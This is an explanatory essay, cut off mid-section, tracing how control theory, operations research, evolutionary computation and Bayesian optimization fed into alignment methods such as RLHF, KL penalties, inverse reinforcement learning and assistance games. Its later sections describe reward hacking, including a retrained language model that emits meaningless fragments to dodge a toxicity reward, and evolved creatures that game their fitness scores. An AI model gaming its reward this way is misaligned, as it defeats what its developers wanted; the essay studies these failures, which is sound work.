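# How evolutionary computation, operations research, control theory and Bayesian optimization have shaped AI alignment methods

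## Optimization, alignment and the four research communities

Optimization is the search for the best option according to a measure that someone has written down. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, and much of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down a measure of that. Companies face both problems when they train a language model to be helpful and harmless, because engineers have to turn that goal into a number and then optimize it.

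Mathematicians and engineers in several research communities, including evolutionary computation, operations research, control theory and Bayesian optimization, were building optimizers long before anyone needed them for AI alignment. Alignment researchers adopted some of these tools directly, while others reappeared in alignment research with no traceable link to the earlier work. Each tool relies on assumptions about the problem, and these don't always hold for a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers).

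### What an optimization problem contains

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the general problem like this:

$$\text{minimize } f_0(x) \quad \text{subject to } f_i(x) \le 0, \;\; g_i(x) = 0$$

Here $x$ is the list of variables we can choose. The function $f_0$ is the *objective*, the quantity to minimize. To maximize a quantity instead, we minimize its negative. The remaining lines are *constraints*, conditions that a solution must meet regardless of its objective value.

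Suppose a cook needs at least 5 kilos of dry food, and at least 2 kilos of it must be lentils, for the protein. Lentils cost €3 a kilo and rice €2. The variables are the kilos of lentils, $x$, and of rice, $y$. The objective is to minimize the bill, $3x + 2y$, and the constraints are $x + y \ge 5$ and $x \ge 2$. The cheapest list that meets both constraints is 2 kilos of lentils and 3 of rice, for €12. Five kilos of rice would cost only €10 but would break the lentil constraint. If the cook leaves that constraint out, any competent solver will return five kilos of rice, which is the correct answer to the problem as written.

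Boyd and Vandenberghe sum up this approach as "say what you want, not how to get it". How well it works depends on the shape of the problem. In a convex problem, the objective curves upward like a bowl or is flat, and the constraints leave a region without dents or holes, so any point that is better than all its neighbours is also the best overall. Solvers handle such problems reliably. Boyd and Vandenberghe write that non-convex problems require a compromise. Global methods find the true optimum, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Local methods can handle very large problems by improving on a starting guess, but they don't show how far the result is from the best. Boyd and Vandenberghe give neural network training as an example of a large problem for local methods. Any guarantee that depends on convexity is therefore in doubt when the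 variables are the parameters of a language model.

### Four communities of optimizers

Evolutionary computation is modelled on natural selection. Eiben (2002), in *The most powerful computing in the universe?*, maps the environment to the problem, an individual to a candidate solution, and fitness to the quality of that solution. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a random set of candidates. It scores them, keeps the better ones, makes new candidates from those by random change or by mixing two parents, and repeats. Only the fitness function and the way a string of data encodes a solution depend on the application. That makes the method easy to adapt to new problems, and Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, report successes on engineering tasks from the molecular to the astronomical scale.

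An evolutionary algorithm needs little more than a fitness score. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) describes the "black-box" setting in which theorists study these methods. At each step, the algorithm picks a point based on everything it has tried so far, receives the function's value there, and adds the pair to its history. It has no access to the function's formula or slope. In most artificial evolution, according to *Creativity in Evolution*, the designer fixes the fitness function in advance, and the population climbs to its peak and generally stays there.

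Operations research grew out of a more practical need. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, trace its modern form to Britain in the Second World War, where the armed forces needed help running their early radar systems. Manufacturing and mining took it up after the war, and since the 1960s transport has probably gained the most from it. Its best-known tool is the simplex method, which George Dantzig conceived in 1947 for linear programs, problems like the cook's in which the objective and constraints are all sums of variables times fixed numbers. People who use such a tool know the objective and constraints before the mathematics starts. An airline planner, for example, knows what fuel costs and how many seats a plane has.

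That description fits mathematical programming, the centre of the field, better than it fits operations research as a whole. Decision analysis, a branch that dates from the 1960s, tries to build the objective by questioning the person who has to decide. Petropoulos and colleagues describe its basic method, which comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. An analyst offers someone a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble that yields either the best possible outcome or the worst. The utility of the certain outcome is the probability of winning at which the person is indifferent between the two. Operations researchers therefore had methods for finding out what people want, but an analyst had to question each decision-maker individually and at length.

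Scale is the other limit. Economists and operations researchers began the study of algorithms for sequential decisions under uncertainty. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) reports that their algorithms can usually handle at most about a million states. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, handled the $10^{170}$ positions of Go by learning approximate solutions instead of computing exact ones.

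Control theory studies how to keep a changing system in a desired state. James Watt patented a governor for the steam engine in 1788, a pair of spinning balls that throttled the steam when the engine ran too fast. *Overview of the Field*, a survey of control engineering, describes the modern version as a loop in which a controller senses the system's behaviour, compares it with the desired behaviour, uses a model of how the system responds to work out a correction, and applies it. A household thermostat runs this loop on room temperature. Because radiators stay warm for a while, a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches its target, which is possible only if its designer understood the delay.

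A control engineer starts with a model of the system and either measurements of its state or enough data to estimate it. In optimal control, the engineer also starts with a cost function, and the theory of the 1960s gave exact conditions under which a controller minimizes it. Feedback can make the error grow if a correction comes too late or is too strong. Control theorists therefore put much of their effort into proving stability, which means that bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. In the 1980s, they extended these guarantees to systems whose models are partly wrong.

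The boundaries between these communities are loose. Petropoulos and colleagues give control theory its own entry in an encyclopedia of operations research, while *Overview of the Field* treats operations research as a neighbouring field that shares control theory's use of optimization and game theory but focuses less on dynamics. A tool that alignment researchers took from control theory may therefore belong equally to operations research.

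Bayesian optimization is for functions that are slow or resource-intensive to evaluate, such as a laboratory experiment or a simulation that runs for a day. *Large Language Models as Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) describes the underlying problem as finding the input that minimizes an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible. Evolutionary algorithms typically use many evaluations, whereas Bayesian optimization fits a quick-to-compute statistical model, the *surrogate model*, to the points tested so far. The surrogate predicts the function's value at every untested point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then tests a point where a good result looks likely or the uncertainty is high. A few dozen tests can map a five-dimensional space tolerably well but reveal almost nothing about a space with a billion dimensions, so the standard method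 has to be applied to a choice with far fewer variables than a language model has parameters.

### Why alignment has no given objective

All four communities mostly start from an objective that someone has already chosen. Russell complains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that AI, control theory, operations research, economics and statistics offer little guidance on how to identify the purposes people really have. He quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interfere with needs to be certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell calls a match between the machine's goal and that purpose *value alignment*. Elsewhere, he uses the term "standard model" of AI for the arrangement in which a human inserts a fixed objective, which leaves the match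 to chance.

No formula can measure the quality of a condolence letter written by a language model. *Costs v rewards v preferences*, an essay in the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, divides the history into three steps. Control engineers wrote explicit cost functions to make a machine behave in a certain way. Reinforcement learning used reward functions, which were looser signals from an environment or a game. Preference models came last, and are functions fitted to a record of what people chose. Costs and rewards have a definite value for each situation and action, but human preferences drift, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. A controller that has to use the least energy also has a clear end point, which a model of human preferences lacks.

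Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models that essentially none of these axioms hold for the human judgments. A score fitted to these judgments is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that engineers optimize in place of what people want, though even a rough score can separate good answers from bad ones.

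### How companies train a language model

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text from the web. The resulting network can continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Further training turns it into an assistant. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe for this that was standard when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with figures from OpenAI's InstructGPT.

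Engineers first train the model on roughly ten thousand examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score how good a response is. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

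$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

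The third step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses actions. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible response to a prompt. The model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the probabilities towards responses with higher scores. Fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then using its scores to tune a language model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

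Lambert and colleagues write that RLHF borrowed its optimization methods from control theory, by way of reinforcement learning. In a classical control problem, each action changes the state of the world and so affects all later choices. Lambert explains that in standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response, the complete response receives a single reward, and the response does not determine the next prompt. This leaves hardly any dynamics to control, but they return when companies train agents that take dozens of steps with software tools.

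RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train separate specialist models and then distil their skills into one model.

*Red-teaming* is the search, before and after release, for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can measure and fix the faults. The testers may be employees, outside experts or other programs. This testing focused on the finished language model, and Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that the reward model, where the values enter, had received almost no scrutiny.

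### Measuring how far a model has moved

Many alignment methods need to know how much tuning has changed a model. The usual yardstick is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $P$ makes them than $Q$ does.

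Take a prompt with only two possible responses, yes and no. The *reference model*, meaning the model as it was before tuning, gives each a probability of 0.5. After tuning, the policy says yes with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms the divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

If tuning had changed nothing, the result would be zero. If the reference had assigned "yes" a probability of only 1 per cent, the same policy would score about 3.8, because it would put most of its weight on an answer the old model almost never produced. The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping the policy and the reference in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that practitioners talk about it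 as one.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. In RLHF, they have often subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

### What counts as evidence of influence

That subtraction resembles an old idea from another field, but whether it was borrowed is a historical question, and the evidence comes in three grades. The strongest is in the original paper, where the inventors of a method derive it from an earlier one or cite the earlier one as their source. For example, the 2019 paper that first applied RLHF to language models describes adjusting a setting with a "log-space proportional controller", and proportional controllers are standard in control engineering.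 The second grade is biographical: someone trained in one community moved to another and worked on the same kind of problem there. This makes a transfer likely but doesn't show which ideas were transferred. The weakest grade is resemblance, where two methods share their mathematics and somebody points it out afterwards.

Resemblance is the weakest of these because people who face the same problem can reach the same answer independently. In *Control*, Åström and Kumar (2014) recount an example from the history of control theory. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out when a simple governor is stable and turned to his colleague Edward Routh, who solved the general case in 1877. In Zurich the engineer Aurel Stodola, who was designing governors for water turbines, took the same question to his colleague Adolf Hurwitz, who published a general answer in 1895. Engineers now use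 the result under both names, but Routh and Hurwitz did not know of each other's work and had used different mathematics.

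## Recovering an objective from behaviour, from 1964 to inverse reinforcement learning

If people can't write down what they want, a researcher can watch what they do and work backwards to an objective that would explain it. Control theorists posed this inverse problem in the early 1960s, and machine learning researchers posed it again at the end of the 1990s. Both groups found that many objectives can explain the same behaviour.

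### Kalman's question

Optimal control normally starts with a cost function and derives a control law, the rule that turns measurements into corrections. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from the optimal policy instead and asked which cost functions lead to it. They found ways to solve some simple cases. In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked for all the cost functions that make a given control law optimal, and gave a complete answer for systems that obey linear equations with fixed coefficients. The controller had to measure every state variable and set a single control to a fixed weighted sum of them, and the cost had to be quadratic, meaning a weighted sum of squares and products.

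A room with a heating and cooling unit is about the smallest example. Let $x$ be the gap between the room's temperature and the target, and $u$ the effort of the unit. The gap shrinks by itself at a rate $a$, and the unit pushes against it in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + u, \qquad u = -Kx$$

Suppose the cost is the total over time of $q x^2 + u^2$, so that $q$ is the price of discomfort relative to effort. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, solved an equation of this form and found

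$$q = K(K + 2a)$$

With $a = 1$ and $K = 1$, the unit behaves as if its designer weighted a squared degree three times as heavily as a squared unit of effort. Doubling $K$ raises the implied weight from 3 to 8.

Some stable control laws are not optimal for any sensible cost function of this kind. Let $a = -1$, so that the gap grows if nobody intervenes. Any $K$ above 1 brings the room back to its target, but $K = 1.5$ gives $q = -0.75$, so the cost function would reward discomfort.

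Kalman's general test uses the return difference. If you cut the feedback loop and send in a sine wave of size one at the cut, the return difference is the gap between that wave and the signal that comes back round. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the size of this gap is at least one at every frequency. In the room example, the condition reduces to $K(K+2a) \ge 0$, which means that $q$ must not be negative. Engineers had long used feedback to make a machine less sensitive to variations in its parts, and Kalman's theorem showed that optimal laws are the ones that do this.

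Even a control law that passes the test is optimal for more than one cost. Palan, Barratt and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the optimal law unchanged. They also used Kalman's result to learn a control law from a few noisy demonstrations, by requiring the law to be optimal for some quadratic cost. In their simulations, plain imitation often produced laws with infinite cost when demonstrations were scarce, while the constrained version never did. The borrowing is documented, since they credit the idea to Kalman's 1964 paper and named the constraint after him.

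### The pilots in the NASA report

Obermayer and Muckler, working at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract, doubted that anyone could supply the cost function that optimal control requires. Optimal control leaves the engineer to define optimality, "an obligation he can only imperfectly fulfill". In practice, designers tried one cost function after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement. Obermayer and Muckler suggested inferring the cost function from the behaviour of people who already controlled machines.

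Obermayer and Muckler used a computer program to solve for the weights in each human operator's cost function. The operators watched an error on a display and moved a control to cancel it, as a pilot does when chasing another aircraft in a simulator. The program used linear equations that other researchers had already fitted to such operators and published. With three state variables, Obermayer and Muckler had enough equations to find only three weights, so they fixed the weight on effort at one and assumed that the cost did not depend on products of different variables. They also left out the operators' reaction time, which did not fit the theory.

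The results were inconclusive. In all eight cases from a 1963 NASA study of pilots, one of the three weights came out negative, as if the pilots wanted more of one kind of error. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that the pilots might have been minimizing the absolute size of the error instead of its square, or responding to signals that the fitted equations left out. For one operator in another data set, adding a moderate response to a missing signal was enough to produce an acceptable cost function. The data were also sparse, generally with one subject per condition, and the experimenters' instructions had implied only "some vague minimization of error".

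### Inverse reinforcement learning

Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of how firms' demand for labour changes over time. Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in a 1998 paper that cites Sargent's study, a textbook on decision analysis, and articles on the gaits of horses and the foraging of bees, but not Kalman or Bellman and Kalaba. *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) reviewed the history of both approaches, partly because earlier research had left the connections between them unclear. On this evidence, Russell drew on economics and biology, and his work resembles Kalman's but did not derive from it.

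Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They used a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves among states. Each state has a reward, and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor $\gamma$ that is less than one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the rewards from the agent's policy.

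Suppose we know the transition probabilities, and label the actions so that the observed policy always takes action $a_1$. Put the transition probabilities for each action $a$ into a matrix $P_a$ and the rewards into a vector $R$. The value $V$ of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of where the policy leads next, so

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

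The policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to more valuable states on average. That means $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ for every other action $a$. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in the same way for his robotics students:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. The same is true if every state has the same reward, because then all actions lead to the same total reward.

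Consider a cat that can be in the kitchen or the garden and can move to either at each step. It always goes to the kitchen, or stays there. Write $R_k$ and $R_g$ for the two rewards and let $\gamma = 0.9$. A cat that spends the rest of its days in the kitchen collects $10R_k$ in total, so the kitchen's value is $10R_k$. The garden's value is $R_g + 9R_k$, since the cat leaves it after one step. The kitchen is the better destination if

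$$10R_k - (R_g + 9R_k) = R_k - R_g \ge 0$$

Knowing the cat's policy perfectly therefore gives only one inequality. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden satisfy it, and so do rewards of 0 and −100.

The two explanations predict different behaviour once something changes. If a flood makes the kitchen 10 points worse, a cat with the first set of rewards moves to the garden, while a cat with the second stays in the kitchen. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past behaviour aren't enough to predict how people will respond to a new government policy, because people change their behaviour when the rules change.

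Among the reward functions that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell chose the one that makes it beat its alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, which the simplex method can solve. They also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the margin for the cat is widest when the kitchen has a reward of 1 and the garden has a reward of −1, although nothing the cat did suggests that it dislikes the garden.

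The ambiguity matters less when a machine only has to copy an expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's unknown rewards, even though the algorithm may never recover those rewards.

### What more observation can settle

Ng and Russell's agent always takes the best action, so its behaviour shows what it prefers but not how strongly. Cao and colleagues studied an agent that gets a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for keeping its choices random. It takes every action some of the time but favours the better ones. When $\lambda = 1$ and there are two actions, its choices follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

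The frequencies are still not enough. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that this leads to state $s'$. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards $f$ consistent with the policy are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function that gives one number to each state. This number is the value of being in that state, and the policy carries no information about it. A count of unknowns gives the same result. The cat has two actions in each of two rooms, which makes four rewards to find. Its policy supplies two independent numbers, the probability of choosing the kitchen from each room, so two unknowns remain.

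An observer cannot tell whether the cat enjoys going to the kitchen or goes because of what it can do afterwards. A second, less patient cat with the same tastes would help, because the future counts for less in its choices. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to a single added constant. In practice, the discount rates or environments must differ enough that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the recovered rewards. Researchers also have to know that both agents have the same rewards, which is hard to establish for two people.

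### Preferences and mistakes

All these results assume that the agent pursues its rewards competently, apart from randomness of a known form. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a set of preferences and a "planner" that turns preferences into actions. The cat may go to the kitchen because it likes it there and chooses well, because it hates it there and reliably chooses the worst option, or because it has no preference and follows a habit. Each pair of preferences and planner predicts the same movements, so no amount of observation can tell them apart.

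Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help to recover its objective, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the agent is perfectly rational and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to describe both their wishes and their particular biases.

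Obermayer and Muckler had run into a small version of this problem. Their negative weights could mean either that the pilots wanted more error or that the equations described the pilots badly. They chose the second reading because they already knew what pilots want. People use similar background knowledge to infer each other's wishes. A learning system also needs such assumptions, and it can't get them from behaviour alone.

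### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected to a different assumption, that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. It would learn more if the person showed it where the spare coffee is and let it try the machine. The robot also shouldn't adopt the reward it infers as its own, because it would then try to get coffee for itself instead of for its owner.

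Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a hidden parameter $\theta$. It is a game of partial information because only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human act. Because the reward is shared, both players gain when the human teaches the robot about $\theta$.

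In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth $\theta$, and staples, each worth $1 - \theta$. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

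Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state, a kind of problem Karl Åström was working on in control theory in 1965. The reduction makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general game of partial information, though it can still be very hard. The researchers also tested teaching in a simulated grid world with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to inform the robot led to better robot behaviour than efficient ones on every measure. The weak point is the assumption that the human and robot agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

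### Russell's charge against four fields

Russell, who co-invented this game, now calls it an *assistance game* and proposes it as a replacement for the standard model of AI, which assumes a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he finds the same fault in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. AI researchers learned in the 1980s to build systems that are uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, and Russell finds it unclear why they didn't also make the systems uncertain about the objective.

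Stuart Russell wants machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want. If the machine could get no further evidence about their preferences, its uncertainty would make no difference, because it could optimize the average of the possible objectives.

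Critics reply that there was never a doctrine to overturn. Most AI algorithms take a stated goal as input because researchers need one to study anything else. Researchers in human–robot interaction had also long struggled with goals that are hard to write down. Uncertainty about the objective would have made the systems of the time more complex without much benefit.

The 1965 NASA report supports the critics' account of the history. It calls the choice of cost function "arbitrary and subjective" and describes engineers who changed it until they liked the result. Those engineers did not believe in a fixed, given objective, but they built controllers that simply minimized the last cost function they had chosen. That was safe enough while somebody could inspect each design before an aircraft flew with it. Russell's criticism applies more strongly to a machine that acts where nobody can check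 and correct it first.

### Why language models learn from comparisons

Language model training also uses demonstrations, but only for imitation, not to infer a reward. The reward model is trained on comparisons, which have several advantages over demonstrations when the behaviour is text.

A demonstration shows what someone did but not what they rejected. Inverse reinforcement learning fills this gap by comparing the observed action with all the alternatives. This is practical when there are few alternatives, but a hundred-word answer has more than anyone could list. Asking a person to choose between two answers identifies one alternative they rejected.

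Demonstrations also need a skilled demonstrator. Palan and colleagues point out that comfortable driving is hard to define but easy for a human driver to show. Much of what people ask of a language model, however, is hard to demonstrate. Someone who couldn't write a good sonnet may still recognize the better of two, so comparisons can teach a model to write better than the people who judge it.

Comparing complete responses also removes one source of ambiguity. A standard RLHF episode ends with the response, so the reward can't be confused with the value of later states. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula leaves $f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. The only unknown is $v(s)$, a constant for each prompt, which cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. Engineers still have to decide which pairs are worth asking about, and Bayesian optimization can help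 with that.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because the Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that people choose according to quality and make mistakes only at random. If the judges regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will learn to score confidence as if it were quality.

### Turning the inverse problem on the models

Inverse methods have since returned as a way to infer the objective a language model has learned. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this on models whose training objective they knew. They used RLHF to tune small language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier in place of human judges, and then tried to recover that objective from the models' outputs.

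For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the tuned model with one from the original and treated the tuned model's as preferred. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these pairs, estimating a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single function, so that an auditor can see how much uncertainty remains about the reward. They split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

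The recovered reward scored the tuned model's text higher in 75 per cent of pairs for the one-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter model. When the hidden objective was helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both sizes. Bou and colleagues emphasize that the distribution narrows sharply over the five rounds, and they take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. But a narrower distribution only means greater confidence, and accuracy on pairs was slightly higher, at 76 per cent, when they fitted the reward in a single round.

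A stronger test was to retrain the original model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy in ways its designers did not want. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original classifier.

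Bou and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the distribution, which measures uncertainty about the reward, could identify outputs affected by irrelevant keywords inserted into some prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this uncertainty scored 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, which Bou and colleagues admit is restrictive for complex behaviour. They could also check their answer against the true objective, which an auditor of a commercial model would not have. The auditor would also need access to the company's untuned model to build the pairs.

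## Early warnings about optimizing an imperfect measure, 2006 to 2022

Two older fields had already described the kind of failure seen in the language model that learned to write "Edit. And" because such fragments contain no toxic words. Decision analysts had proved that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed. Researchers in evolutionary computation had been telling stories for decades about programs that earned perfect scores but did nothing useful. The two warnings concern different kinds of error in a measure, and both occur in language model training.

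### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company asks analysts to estimate the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the company should expect to get less than that estimate, even if the analysts' errors average out to zero for each project. This is because picking the highest estimate favours projects the analysts happened to overrate as well as projects that are good.

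Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive, and it averages 0.85. The option with the highest estimate is chosen but is worth zero, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options it rises to 1.54, because the highest of ten estimates tends to be larger than the highest of three.

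The result doesn't depend on normal errors or equal true values. Write $V_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $j$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The right-hand side is the error in an estimate that nobody selected for being high, so it averages zero. The left-hand side is the disappointment, which is at least as large as the right-hand side, so its average can't be negative.

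The curse weakens when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually gets the highest estimate. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a consultant told them about an error in their simulation. Shared errors also do less harm. If the analysts overrate or underrate every project by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the company is disappointed no more than it is pleasantly surprised.

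This result is related to the older winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently described the same bias in a 2007 paper on decision trees, which has been cited three times. Gelman stresses that the decision itself may be sound. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the project with the highest one is still the best choice, and the company's only mistake is to budget on that estimate.

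Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mark down high estimates according to how noisy they are. The decision-maker first states, as a probability distribution, what options of this kind are usually worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines this distribution with the estimate. If the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate's error is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected value is

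$$\hat{\mu} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

In the first example, every option is worth zero, so $m$ and $\tau^2$ are both zero and the formula returns zero for any estimate.

The correction can also change which project looks better. Suppose projects in some industry are worth €0 on average, with a standard deviation of €1 million. Analysts know project A well and value it at €1.5 million, with a standard error of €0.5 million. They know little about project B and value it at €2 million, with a standard error of €1 million. The formula keeps four fifths of the first estimate and half of the second, so the corrected estimates are €1.2 million for A and €1 million for B.

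In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the probability distributions needed to correct for the curse come from. A company that drills hundreds of oil wells can use its own records, but a new kind of decision has no such records, so the correction is only as accurate as someone's guess at the distributions.

### What evolved when the score was wrong

The second warning comes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of results that had surprised them. They received 90 accounts and published 32. Until then, the stories had circulated mostly by word of mouth, because researchers treated the surprises as bugs to fix before the real experiment.

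Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall, motionless towers. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose almost tenfold, but the creatures that earned them never jumped. They were long poles with a heavy "head" on top, and they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

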